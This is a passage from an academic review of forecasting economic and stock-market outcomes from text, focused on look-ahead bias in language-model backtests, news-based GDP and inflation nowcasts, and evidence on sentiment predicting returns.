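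*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) gives the example of a headline from 28 July 2020, "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients". The next day, Kodak's shares closed 318 percent higher. A model trained to predict the words of that week's news learns to associate Kodak and the loan with soaring shares. If a researcher later asks whether the headline was good for the share price, the model may answer "good" because of that association, and in a backtest the answer would look like a successful forecast.

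A model can have hindsight about which words or firms mattered without having memorized the outcome. A model trained after 2020 has learned to associate "coronavirus" with closed factories and falling markets. It may score a January 2020 headline about a new virus as very negative without recalling any particular share price.

A language model that has memorized the right outcome can only do better in a backtest, but other information from its training data can make it do worse. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) give the example of a neutral headline announcing that Google will publish its third-quarter results tomorrow. A model that has memorized the poor results would label the headline bad news, while a model that has learned only that Google had a good year would label it good news. Glasserman and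 Lin call interference from general knowledge about a company a *distraction effect*.

### Testing only after the training cutoff

The simplest remedy is to test the model only on outcomes from after its training text ends, but this makes the test period short. For a model with a cutoff of December 2023, there are fewer than three years of monthly outcomes by the end of 2026, and newer models have even less. The earlier example of a 3 percent gain needed 171 months to reach significance.

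The training cutoff may be uncertain, since many developers don't publish one. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched the training text of OLMo-2, an open model, for passages from Federal Reserve statements and minutes. The latest document they found was from November 2022, a year before the stated cutoff. An early end is harmless, but when the cutoff is unknown, it is safest to start the test at the model's release.

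Researchers can also compare language models' accuracy before and after their training cutoffs. TimesX did this and found that errors rose after the cutoff, but one period may simply be harder to forecast than the other. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o over the same period, which falls after GPT-3.5's cutoff but is partly covered by GPT-4o's training data. GPT-4o is also the more capable model, so it could forecast better even without having seen the outcomes.

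### Removing names and dates

Another remedy is to hide which company the text is about. Glasserman and Lin replaced company and product names in headlines with "Blahblahblah" and had GPT-3.5 score both versions. They simulated buying shares after good news and selling them short after bad news. The table gives average daily returns in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), before trading costs.

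| Headlines | Period | With names | Without names | p-value of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | Before cutoff | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.07 |
| Reuters, large companies | Before cutoff | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.02 |
| Collected from the web | After cutoff | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| Reuters, large companies | After cutoff | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.06 |

Removing the company names raised returns before the training cutoff, whereas it should have lowered them if recall had been the main influence. Glasserman and Lin conclude that distraction reduced returns more than recall increased them. The comparison measures only the net effect, so recall could still have increased returns substantially.

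One example shows how information about later events can make a prediction worse. After Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 rated the news bad for Allergan when the company's name was included and good when it was not. Allergan's shares rose 6 percent at first, but the deal collapsed six months later. The bad rating may have reflected that collapse, even though the question was about the next day.

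Their method also leaves clues. The edited Allergan headline still contained Pfizer's name and the price, enough to identify the deal. It removed "Microsoft" and "Xbox" from another headline but left the name of the Xbox game "Halo Infinite". Removing more clues also removes more of the news, including facts that a forecaster could properly have used. Economic text is even harder to disguise because a central bank statement about a pandemic reveals its year without giving a date.

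Telling the model to ignore later events is easier but unreliable. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models recalled later economic figures even when told to use only information from before a set date.

### Measuring what the model remembers

Gao and colleagues try to detect the bias instead of removing it. Their measure, *Lookahead Propensity* (LAP), has had two versions. The first, from December 2025, measures how familiar the headline is to the model:

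LAP = exp[average of ln pₙ over the least likely 20 percent of tokens]

pₙ is the probability the model gives to token n after reading the tokens before it. If a headline has ten tokens and the two least likely have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, LAP is √(0.01 × 0.04) = 0.02. Unusual words should get higher probabilities if the model saw the headline in training.

But familiar wording also raises these probabilities. Arunkumar and colleagues tested the same kind of score on Federal Reserve documents, using passages found in OLMo-2's training text as evidence of what the model had seen. The score separated short statements from longer minutes, but among documents of the same type and year, it hardly distinguished those found in the training text from the rest. Even a perfectly accurate score would show only that the model had seen the headline, not that it had learned the outcome.

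A 2026 revision asks about the outcome directly. The model gets the company's name and the date, without the headline, and has to answer whether the share price went "up" or "down", or "unknown" if it doesn't recall. The new measure is

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

If the model gives "up" a probability of 0.7, "down" 0.1 and "unknown" 0.2, LAP is 0.8. Gao and colleagues then test whether headline scores predict returns better when LAP is high:

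r = firm effect + date effect + φs + ηLAP + δ(s × LAP) + u

where r is the next day's return and s is the headline score (1 for good news, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad). A positive δ is their sign of look-ahead bias.

The study used Llama-3.3-70B, which has a cutoff of December 2023, and 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023. Good news predicted a return 0.14 percentage point higher than neutral news when the model recalled nothing, a LAP of zero (φ = 0.141), and 0.30 point higher when it was certain (φ + δ, where δ = 0.162, t = 3.64). The average effect was 0.21 point, so setting LAP to zero would remove about a third of it. Higher LAP also strengthened predictions of companies' investment from their earnings calls, but by less.

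The recalled directions predicted returns on their own in the half of the sample with higher LAP, so the model seems to remember some outcomes. But δ may overstate the bias. LAP was highest in 2020, averaging about 0.88. Share prices moved a lot that year, so good and bad news could have had larger effects even for a model with no memory of that year.

Gao and colleagues repeated the test on headlines from 2024, after the cutoff, and found no significant δ. This only weakly supports their explanation, because LAP was almost zero for every headline, so there was too little variation to detect an effect. More usefully, the headline scores still predicted returns, with an effect of 0.44, twice the earlier average. This suggests the scores didn't depend on the model's memory of outcomes, although 2024 is only one year.

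### Training models on text up to a fixed date

A model trained only on text from before the forecast date cannot recall the outcome or use hindsight, provided the dates are right. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built two families of such models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, with a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. As a check, they had the ChronoBERT models fill in the names of US presidents, and none could name a president first elected after its training cutoff.

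Training models only on text from before a cutoff date is expensive, because each cutoff needs its own training run. It also produces weaker models, because early cutoffs leave little text to learn from. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger family of such models, PIT-4B, with four billion parameters (adjustable weights). The paper says that excluding later text reduces performance very little, but PIT-4B averaged 58 percent on seven tests of language and common sense, compared with 69 percent for Google's Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of similar size.

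Teaching a model to follow instructions can introduce later knowledge even if the model was first trained only on text up to a given year, because people or newer models usually write the examples. To avoid this, *DatedGPT* builds questions and answers from each year's own documents, using only content from the source document and connecting words. Modern language models still choose the documents and write the questions, so the questions may reflect some hindsight about what is worth asking.

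He et al. tested their models by turning headlines into embeddings and using ridge regression, fitted only to past returns, to forecast next-day returns. They judged the resulting portfolios by their *Sharpe ratio*, the average return divided by its standard deviation. From 2008 to mid-2023, the ratio was 4.80 with ChronoBERT, 4.48 with ChronoGPT and 4.90 with Llama 3.1, which is far larger and was trained on text through 2023. They conclude that lookahead bias is modest in this task. Their result for StoriesLM supports this conclusion, since that model was trained on news up to 1963 and still achieved 3.42.

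In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) asked ChronoGPT whether headlines were favorable. Trading on its answers produced a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 for Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat and 1.76 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two ordinary models. They infer that at least 54 to 62 percent of the predictability survives without leakage. The rest reflects both look-ahead bias and the ordinary models' better language skills. Those skills can matter a lot, since the ratio for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was only 0.38, even though its training text was more recent than ChronoGPT's.

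### The DatedGPT test

DatedGPT allows a closer comparison because its models share the same design but have different cutoffs. The family has twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters each and cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each model was trained on about 100 billion tokens, so later models saw newer text but about the same amount of it.

The test used 61,290 firm-day headlines from 2014 to 2024. For the clean score, the model with a cutoff in the previous year labeled each headline good, bad or neutral. For the biased score, the 2024 model labeled all of them. The regression separating the two is

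r = firm effect + date effect + β₁c + β₂(z − c) + ε

where c is the clean score, z is the 2024 model's score, and z − c is the extra signal from later training. The same test covered PIT-4B and ChronoGPT. In the table, the effects are the change in next-day return, in basis points, for a one-standard-deviation change in the score.

| Model | Clean score: effect | 2024 model's score: effect | Extra signal: effect | Sharpe ratio, clean | Sharpe ratio, 2024 model |
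|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 28.3 | 33.0 | 26.4 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| PIT-4B | 29.6 | 32.7 | 40.1 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| PIT-4B, instruction-tuned | 5.9 | 9.7 | 12.2 | 0.86 | 1.46 |
| ChronoGPT, instruction-tuned | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.59 | 1.22 |

*DatedGPT* reports the 26.4 basis points as its "lookahead premium" (t = 10.65). Replacing the clean score with the 2024 model's raised the effect by only 17 percent and the Sharpe ratio by 14 percent, far less than the near doubling of predictive power from later training that the premium seems to suggest. For PIT-4B, the premium was 40.1 basis points, but the effect rose by only 3.1.

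The difference arises because the regression can be rewritten as

r = firm effect + date effect + (β₁ − β₂)c + β₂z + ε

so β₂ measures what the 2024 model's score adds when the forecaster already has the clean one. As with forecast encompassing, a second score can add something just by making different mistakes, so part of the premium may come from combining two imperfect readings. Running the same regression with two clean models, such as those with cutoffs one and two years before the headline, would show how much.

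The result for DatedGPT, which was trained without any later text, is more secure. Its labels predicted returns about as well as those of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an ordinary model more than twice as large (28.3 and 29.5 basis points, respectively). ChronoGPT's results were weak here but good with embeddings, which suggests that its embeddings contain useful information but that it answers the question poorly.

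### Memory of GDP figures

*Reading or Remembering?*, published in November 2026, tests for the same bias in economic forecasts. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models the name of a quarter and asked whether the first estimate of annualized US GDP growth had been above or below 2 percent. They covered 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024 and scored the answers by *AUC*, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen strong-growth quarter above a randomly chosen weak-growth quarter.

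A model can score above 0.5, the AUC expected from guessing, without having memorized the outcomes. If it tends to answer "above" for recent years, and growth was often strong in those years, its score will look like evidence of memorization. The ChronoGPT model with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.64 overall and 0.59 on the 53 quarters whose figures came out after its cutoff. A test for memorization should therefore compare a model's AUC with that of a model that can't have seen the outcomes, using the same questions.

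The main benchmark, a "gated" ChronoGPT that uses a model with a cutoff before each date, scored 0.48. Seven ordinary models from 2024 scored between 0.66 and 0.83, and six of them were significantly better than the benchmark after a correction for multiple tests. These models seem to remember which years had strong growth. Too few years contained both strong and weak quarters to show whether they remember individual quarters.

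### Whether the memory improves nowcasts

Arunkumar and colleagues then tested whether this memory made nowcasts look more accurate. Their baseline used eleven monthly series as the data stood at the time of each nowcast. The text models added answers to questions about the latest Federal Reserve statement or minutes, such as whether the risk to growth was high or low. The researchers made three nowcasts for each of 50 quarters from 2012 to 2024, leaving out the second and third quarters of 2020, and scored them against the first release.

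The table shows some of the results.

| Model reading the documents | Memory of GDP (AUC) | GDP nowcast: relative RMSE | Inflation nowcast: relative RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, gated | 0.48 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| ChronoGPT, 2011 cutoff | 0.64 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| ChronoGPT, 2024 cutoff | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.66 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.78 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
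| Mistral-7B | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

Arunkumar and colleagues measure contamination by how much lower a model's RMSE is than that of the gated ChronoGPT. For the eight models whose training data could have included the outcomes, the reduction ranged from −0.9 to 3.4 percent for GDP and from −4.2 to 0.9 percent for inflation. None of the differences was significant after correction. Mistral-7B recalled GDP most accurately but didn't improve the GDP nowcast, and its inflation nowcast was the second worst of all the models tested.

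This doesn't rule out a bias large enough to matter. With only 50 quarters, the GDP test had an 80 percent chance of detecting a reduction only if it was about 9 to 13 percent or more. A bias of 3 percent, as large as several of the gains that other studies attribute to text, would go unnoticed. The estimates also depended on two unusual years. All eight GDP reductions became negative when 2021 was excluded, and none was negative when 2020 was excluded.

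The baseline was also weak for GDP, with an RMSE of 1.91, slightly worse than the 1.89 from always predicting the average of past growth. The inflation baseline was much better, with an RMSE of 1.15 against 2.41 for the past average, and no model using the documents improved on it.

### Why the estimates of the bias differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the measures. DatedGPT's 26.4 basis points and its 17 percent gain are calculated from the same scores. Gao and colleagues' regression estimate of about a third assumes that LAP, rather than the size of price movements in 2020, explains why some headlines predicted returns better. The models that He and colleagues compare differ in size and training as well as cutoff, so neither the small gap they found with embeddings nor the larger one with prompts isolates the bias.

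The task also affects how easily a model can use memorized outcomes. Asking whether a headline is good for a named company's shares lets the model use them directly. With embeddings, memorized outcomes help only if the regression can learn from past returns how to extract them. The Federal Reserve test is also indirect, because the questions concern a document's tone and the model does not forecast GDP itself.

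Training on later data can make forecasts worse. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models with known training cutoffs that forecast stock market returns from past returns alone. For the United States, models trained on data from after the forecast date had larger squared errors in 18 of 20 comparisons. The result may not carry over to text, because numbers don't identify an event as a headline does. But it shows that a backtest isn't necessarily too optimistic just because the model had access to later data.

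Model size probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. In the GDP memory test, the AUC of the Qwen2.5 models rose from 0.66 with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.79 with 7 billion, and stayed there with 14 billion. The Llama model that Gao and colleagues used has 70 billion parameters, more than 50 times as many as DatedGPT. The largest models available in late 2026 may have memorized even more, and no dated versions of them exist for comparison.

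## Results for growth, inflation and employment

Forecasts that use news text are usually more accurate than forecasts based only on the target's past values. It is harder to tell whether they also improve on the other forecasts available, partly because the four largest studies use different baselines.

| Study | Text | Test period | Official data at each forecast date | Hardest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
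| Turrell and colleagues | About 500,000 articles from three British newspapers | Early 2000s to 2018 | Target known up to the previous month | Past values and two factors from 33 series |
| Ellingsen and colleagues | 22.5 million Dow Jones articles | 1996–2020 | Real-time vintages | Survey of Professional Forecasters |
| Barbaglia and colleagues | 6.6 million articles from six US newspapers | 2002–2019 | Real-time vintages | Past values and three indexes of economic conditions |
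| *Forecasting GDP in Europe with Textual Data* | 27 million articles from 26 newspapers | 2007–2019 | Vintages from 2011 on (2016 for GDP) | Three monthly indicators and six confidence surveys |

### Three British newspapers

Turrell and colleagues forecast nine British series: GDP, unemployment, consumer prices, business investment, household consumption, industrial production, services output and two measures of financial conditions. Compared with a regression on one past value, simple text measures improved forecasts of the real economy most and barely improved those of financial conditions. Few measures cut the RMSE by 20 percent or more for any target.

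The best word list came from central banks' financial stability reports. It did well on ordinary newspapers, probably because most of its words are general, such as "sluggishness". Measures of tone were more informative than measures of uncertainty. In regressions fitted to the whole sample, past GDP explained 8 percent of the variation in GDP growth nine months ahead. Adding the two best tone measures, one at a time, raised this to 27 and 30 percent, while no uncertainty measure raised it above 10 percent.

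Many of the machine-learning models cut the RMSE by 30 percent or more, and they kept most of this advantage when the baseline included the two factors. The test against that baseline had 27 comparisons at each horizon, one for each combination of target and newspaper. The neural network was significantly more accurate at the 10 percent level in 7 of them three months ahead, 15 six months ahead and 14 nine months ahead, whereas chance alone would produce one or two at each horizon. Turrell, Kalamara and colleagues later wrote in a summary, *Machine learning the news for better macroeconomic forecasting* (2020), that news improves the forecasts only with supervised machine learning. This fits the weak results of the simple measures against the richer baseline.

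The choice of machine learning method also mattered. Ridge regression and the neural network did well, while the lasso and the elastic net seemed to make almost no use of the text. Ardia and colleagues had more success with an elastic net, but they gave it tone series already sorted by topic instead of counts of individual words.

The test gave the baseline more recent data than real forecasters had. Britain's statistics office started publishing monthly GDP only in 2018, yet both models always received the previous month's figure. This probably made the text look less useful than it would have been to those forecasters, since timeliness is one of its main advantages.

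### News topics against more than 100 economic series

Ellingsen and colleagues compared news with FRED-MD, a standard database of more than 100 monthly US series on output, jobs, housing, prices, interest rates and the stock market. They forecast quarterly growth in GDP, consumption and investment using either their 80 news topics or FRED-MD. For each source, they tried a lasso, principal components and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

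For consumption, news gave better forecasts than FRED-MD in seven of nine combinations of horizon and month, and most of the differences were statistically significant. For investment, FRED-MD gave better forecasts in all nine. For GDP, neither source was significantly better. Ellingsen and colleagues suggest that households form their expectations partly from the news, while the professionals who make investment decisions rely on other information.

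They also compared the best news model with three other forecasts. The table shows the model's relative RMSE for forecasts made in the second month of a quarter, which allow the fairest comparison with the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

| Target and horizon | Constant growth | Regression on past growth | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption, current quarter | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.17 |
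| Consumption, two quarters ahead | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Investment, current quarter | 0.78 | 0.93 | 1.44 |
| Investment, two quarters ahead | 0.79 | 1.02 | 1.38 |
| GDP, current quarter | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| GDP, two quarters ahead | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1.13 |

News reduced the error of the GDP nowcast by 14 percent compared with assuming constant growth (a random walk with drift). Compared with a regression on past growth, the reduction was only 3 percent and not significant. The professionals' forecasts were far better than the news model's. Consumption was the only variable for which news significantly beat the regression on past growth, and the only one for which most of the differences from the professionals' forecasts could be due to chance. These figures overstate the accuracy of the news forecasts, because Ellingsen and colleagues picked the best of the three methods after seeing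 the results.

A second experiment avoided that hindsight by combining the three news forecasts and the three FRED-MD forecasts with weights based only on earlier errors. For forecasts made in the first month of a quarter, the news models got more than 70 percent of the weight for consumption and more than 50 percent for GDP in most of the period from 2002 to 2020. Even for investment, they got more than 20 percent at the longer horizons. As with forecast encompassing, a positive weight suggests that news adds information the other forecasts lack.

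Ellingsen and colleagues added tone to the topics by multiplying each topic's share by the tone of its most typical article. This made the consumption forecasts worse and barely changed the others. They blame the crude word list they used to measure tone.

### Tone scores in the United States and Europe

Barbaglia and colleagues' averaged tone forecast beat their US baseline for every target except GDP, where the difference was not significant (p = 0.143), but the gains were small. Adding a tone score lowered the RMSE by at most 5.5 percent for GDP and consumer prices, 2.7 percent for employment and 1.2 percent for industrial production. The gain for industrial production was highly significant (p = 0.006) but too small to matter. The RMSE reductions all seem to come from models fitted to the whole sample, so a forecaster would probably have gained even less.

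The European study by the same team translated articles from German, French, Italian and Spanish into English and scored them with the same software. Its baseline is harder to beat in one respect, because it includes the European Commission's monthly surveys of consumers and businesses. Tone still reduced the mean squared error by more than 20 percent at some horizons, a relative RMSE of about 0.89. The table shows where the average of the six tone forecasts beat the baseline at the 10 percent significance level. For GDP, it separates near from far horizons at 165 days before the release.

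| Target | Near horizons | Far horizons |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | Germany, Spain, France, UK | All five countries |
| Unemployment | Germany, Spain, France, UK | Germany, Spain, France, Italy |
| Industrial production | Germany, Spain, France, UK | Germany, Spain, Italy, UK |
| Consumer prices | Germany, Italy, UK | Spain, France, Italy, UK |

Thirty-two of the 40 tests were successful, far more than chance would produce. The individual scores did much worse, and only 22 of their 60 results for GDP were significant. No single score improved the German or Italian nowcasts, and the tone of manufacturing news improved only the British nowcast.

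Some of the average's success may come from averaging itself. The method chooses a separate set of official indicators for each tone score, so the average combines six selections of official data, while the baseline uses one. For British GDP at far horizons, the average beat the baseline (p = 0.032) even though none of the six scores did so individually. Repeating the exercise with six placebo scores would show how much of the gain depends on the news.

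### Indexes from topics and language models

Leif Anders Thorsrud, one of Ellingsen's co-authors, had earlier combined 80 news topics with their tone to nowcast the economy. According to Turrell and colleagues, his nowcasts were broadly competitive with forecasts based on expert judgment, a more favorable result than the US comparison with professional forecasters.

Leland Bybee and colleagues applied a topic model to more than 800,000 Wall Street Journal articles. According to *Parsing the pulse* (Kwon, Park and colleagues, 2025), the articles' attention to recession topics closely followed output and employment and significantly improved business-cycle forecasts.

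Kwon and colleagues, at the Bank for International Settlements, used language models instead of topics to analyze about 200,000 Wall Street Journal articles from January 2000 to April 2025. GPT-4.1 mini picked out 47,000 articles about growth and 28,000 about inflation. GPT-5 mini then labeled each one as pointing up or down and recorded whether demand or supply was responsible. The indexes add up the labels, counting +1 for up and −1 for down. When the researchers read 300 of the classified articles, they agreed with 92 percent of the classifications and found the direction reversed in less than 2 percent.

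They describe the indexes as tracking official data closely. The growth index falls in every recession, but its month-to-month correlation with the data is modest. Its rank correlation was 0.16 with annual payroll growth in the same month and about zero with industrial production, although the index tended to move before production did. The inflation index had a correlation of 0.25 with consumer price inflation.

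Kwon and colleagues conclude that the indexes improve the forecasts of simple statistical models, which is weaker evidence than outperforming a large set of indicators would be. Although GPT-5 mini processed each article in a separate session, its labels may still contain hindsight from its training data, which could make an index rise before inflation does.

The most recent data in the sample include a possible false alarm. After the US tariff increases of early 2025, the part of the growth index that reflects household and business demand fell sharply while consumption held up.

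### Language models making live nowcasts

Forecasting unpublished figures rules out this kind of hindsight. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had four language models with web search estimate 16 US indicators every hour until each official release, for releases from December 2025 to May 2026. The main baseline was Bloomberg's consensus, the median forecast of a panel of professional economists.

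Their main measure weights each indicator by how much it usually moves share prices. It turns the difference between a model's nowcast and the consensus into a predicted stock market move around the release, then compares that with the actual move:

score = (S_c − S_m) / (S_c + S_m)

S_m is the model's sum of squared errors in predicting the moves, and S_c is the same sum for the consensus. A model whose forecasts always match the consensus scores 0, and a more useful one scores above 0. Scores near 1 are unrealistic because share prices also move for reasons other than surprises in the data. If these surprises explained 10 percent of the variation in the moves, a model that predicted every figure perfectly would score only about 0.05.

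GPT-5 scored +0.004, which tied the consensus. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B scored somewhat below the consensus but above a standard time-series model, and Qwen3-80B did about as well as the time-series model. The models tended to beat the economists on production and housing and match them on the labor market, but they did worse on spending and prices. Consumer prices, retail sales and the Federal Reserve's preferred price index accounted for 87 percent of the average model's shortfall.

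Zhao and colleagues also simulated hourly $1 bets on prediction markets. On GDP, three of the four language models earned more than the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, though the New York Fed's nowcast did best. On consumer prices, the Cleveland Fed and the consensus beat every language model. There is very little evidence for these rankings because they cover only two months of target periods. GPT-5 made 1,423 bets in one GDP window, but all of them depended on the same official figure.

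A further test in July and August 2026 suggests that some of the models' errors came from overconfidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone scored −0.080, while a team of a coordinator, a researcher and a checker, all using the same model, scored +0.020. In units of each indicator's usual surprise, the single agent's nowcasts differed from the consensus by 0.97 on average, compared with 0.62 for the actual figures, and were on the correct side of the consensus only 38 percent of the time. The team's nowcasts differed from it by 0.26 and were on the correct side 54 percent of the time.

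These results don't measure how much news text adds to the forecasts, because the agents could also look up official statistics and other people's forecasts. Zhao and colleagues ran three tests for copying and found no sign of it. Newer models have replaced all four, so the comparison with economists may be out of date.

### Whether text only arrives earlier

In Ellingsen and colleagues' consumption nowcasts, news was most useful early in the quarter, and its advantage shrank as official figures came in. Between the first and third months of the quarter, the RMSE of the lasso using FRED-MD fell by about 20 percent, while the error of the news-based nowcasts hardly changed. This is the pattern we would expect if text helps because it arrives before the statistics.

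The other studies show a similar pattern over longer periods. For US GDP, Barbaglia and colleagues' tone scores improved the model's fit the most, by about 11 percent, two quarters before the target quarter. The improvement shrank once official figures for the quarter before the target began to arrive. In France, tone reduced forecast errors most in the quarter before the target quarter, and the benefit faded quickly during the target quarter. But for several monthly European series, tone helped more one to three months ahead than at longer horizons.

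The official European GDP estimate comes out about 45 days after the quarter ends, so the publication delay alone can't explain why news is useful for forecasting a year ahead.

In the live test, GPT-5's nowcasts of March consumer price inflation were about 2.7 percent until early April 2026. On 8 April they jumped to around 3 percent, close to the official figure published two days later. Zhao and colleagues point to two events that day: a government report of an unexpectedly large fall in gasoline stocks, and Federal Reserve minutes that mentioned inflation risks. They chose these explanations after the jump, and the gasoline figure was an official statistic, so the example doesn't show that prose caused the change.

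### Whether text contains information that official data lack

The consumption result is the best evidence that news adds information to standard economic data. FRED-MD already includes interest rates, share prices and housing data, yet the news topics gave better forecasts and received most of the weight in the combined forecast. Ellingsen and colleagues also found that news performed better relative to FRED-MD when predicting the final, revised figures than when predicting the first estimates, possibly because news covers activity that the statistical agency measures only later.

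Expectations are a likely source of this extra information. Barbaglia and colleagues sorted sentences from US news by verb tense. In the full sample, future-tense sentences about the economy helped predict GDP at longer horizons, while past-tense ones were more useful for nowcasts. This is consistent with articles reporting both what has happened and what people think will happen.

Information missing from the baseline may still be available in other numerical data. In Spain and Italy, the tone of news about monetary policy was one of the best predictors of GDP. But the scoring software treats "interest", "increase" and "raise" as positive words, so the score tends to rise when the central bank raises rates. Because the European baseline contains no interest rate, some of the text's apparent value may come from the rate itself, which a forecaster could add directly. The same may be true of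 news about banks, because the baseline also lacks share prices and measures of credit conditions.

Professional forecasters outperform the news models, which suggests that the professionals already know much of what the articles add to the statistics, or have something better.

### Whether a few crisis quarters explain the gains

Most of the reduction in Turrell and colleagues' squared errors for British GDP came during the 2008–2009 financial crisis. The European gains in Spain, France and Italy also came mainly in recessions, and the data for those years are the least realistic. The vintages begin in 2011 for the monthly indicators and 2016 for GDP, so the European study can't exactly reproduce the data a forecaster would have had in 2008. Using later figures could have helped either model.

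US consumption is an exception. News had a lower error than FRED-MD even before 2008, and the gap widened during and after the crisis. For investment, FRED-MD did better both before and after the crisis.

For current-quarter consumption, nearly all of the professional forecasters' advantage over the news model came from the Great Recession. News helped most when simple statistical models were slow to adjust to changes in the economy, but the professionals adjusted even faster. Text is therefore likely to be most useful to a forecaster who relies on an automatic model and has no expert forecast to compare it with.

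## Results for stock returns and volatility

A share price forecast has to improve on the current price, which already reflects traders' interpretation of the news and can move within seconds of a headline. If traders interpret an article correctly and immediately, it explains today's price change but doesn't help predict tomorrow's.

Text can still predict returns if prices adjust slowly. Suppose that news makes a company worth 5 percent more, but some traders doubt it at first. The price might rise 4.5 percent that day and the other 0.5 percent later, as they become convinced. Text might also identify riskier companies, whose shareholders earn a higher average return as compensation (a *risk premium*). The forecast is then right, but investors who act on it take on more risk. If neither explanation holds, the apparent gain comes from an error in the test, such as leaked information or a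 lucky result chosen from many attempts. A large gain is therefore more suspicious in a return forecast than in a GDP forecast.

### A pessimistic column and the recovery afterward

*Giving Content to Investor Sentiment* (Tetlock, 2007) studied "Abreast of the Market", a daily Wall Street Journal column about the previous day's trading, from 1984 to 1999. Tetlock counted the column's words in 77 categories of the General Inquirer dictionary and combined the counts into one score, which mostly measured pessimism. He set each year's category weights using the previous year's columns, so no column's score depended on later columns.

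He then regressed the daily return of the Dow Jones index on the previous five days of pessimism, returns and trading volume, along with other controls. The pattern over the following week helps show why the column might predict prices.

| What the column contains | Next day | Rest of the week |
|---|---|---|
| New bad news about companies | Prices fall | Prices stay down |
| Bad news that prices already reflect | No change | No change |
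| Traders' gloomy mood | Prices fall | Prices recover |
| Tetlock's estimate for a one-standard-deviation rise in pessimism | −8.1 basis points | +6.8 basis points |

The estimates fit the third explanation best. The first-day fall was highly significant (t = 3.94) and larger than the Dow's average daily gain. The recovery was also significant, and the remaining 1.3 basis points could easily be due to chance.

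The column appears on the newswires just after the market closes, so traders may simply need until the next morning to react to it. To allow for this, Tetlock measured the return from 10 a.m. the next day, and 6.2 basis points of the fall remained. The effect was much weaker in 1984–1991 than in 1992–1999. Tetlock fitted the regression to the whole sample, as in the test of the European Central Bank's Reddit indicator.

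Tetlock also simulated a simple trading rule that bought the Dow after columns with few negative words and sold it short after columns with many, with cutoffs based on the previous year's columns. The rule earned 4.4 basis points per trade, or 7.3 percent a year, and made money in 12 of 15 years. These returns are before trading costs, and a cost of 4.4 basis points per trade would eliminate them. Commissions on Dow futures were below one basis point, but a trader also pays the gap between buying and selling prices, and large orders move the price.

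Using more recent text, Lachana and Schröder (2025) similarly found that the tone of market commentary on Seeking Alpha, a website for investors, was related to short-term market returns, but that the relationship soon faded.

### The Twitter study and its fifteen test days

In *Twitter mood predicts the stock market*, Bollen, Mao and Zeng (2010) reported a much stronger result. They collected 9.9 million tweets from 28 February to 19 December 2008 and kept those with phrases such as "I feel". One tool scored the tweets as positive or negative, and another, adapted from a psychological questionnaire, scored six moods: Calm, Alert, Sure, Vital, Kind and Happy.

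Bollen and colleagues ran Granger tests to check whether each of the seven series helped predict daily changes in the Dow, using one to seven days of past values. Only Calm was significant at the 5 percent level, with p-values of 0.013 to 0.036 when they used two to five days. This is weak evidence because they ran 49 tests. If the seven series were independent and had no predictive value, at least one would have a p-value of 0.013 or lower about 9 percent of the time for any given number of days, and they tried seven different numbers of days.

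The researchers then trained a neural network on data up to 28 November and had it predict whether the Dow would rise or fall on each trading day from 1 to 19 December. With Calm as an input, it was right on 13 of 15 days, or 86.7 percent. (The abstract says 87.6 percent, apparently with two digits swapped.) Coin tosses would do that well only 0.37 percent of the time, but this calculation ignores the other combinations of moods that the researchers tried. They chose those weeks partly because the market had calmed down, so the result is weak evidence about other periods.

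Lachanski and Pav (2017), in *Shy of the Character Limit*, tried to reproduce Bollen and colleagues' Granger tests. Because the original scoring method was proprietary, they built their own measures of calmness from matching tweets bought from Twitter. For the original period, their better measure gave p-values between 0.03 and 0.08, even though they chose whichever treatment of weekends gave the lowest values. When they added tweets back to July 2007, the p-values rose to between 0.13 and 0.29. Bollen and colleagues gave no reason for starting in February 2008, and Lachanski and Pav suspect that the choice of dates helped produce the result. They can't prove this, because their measure is only an approximation of the original.

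They also point out a possible leak of future data. Bollen and colleagues put the moods on a common scale using averages that covered days before and after each date. They say they didn't do this for the neural network, but it is unclear whether they did it for the Granger tests.

The claimed accuracy is also hard to believe. Pav calculated that anyone who could sustain it would have an annual Sharpe ratio above 8, far higher than that of any published market-timing strategy. Lachanski and Pav say they wrote to the original authors repeatedly from 2012 onward and received no meaningful response. They also say that a 2015 follow-up by Mao and others found a pattern closer to what is usual in research on investor sentiment.

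### Funds that traded on mood

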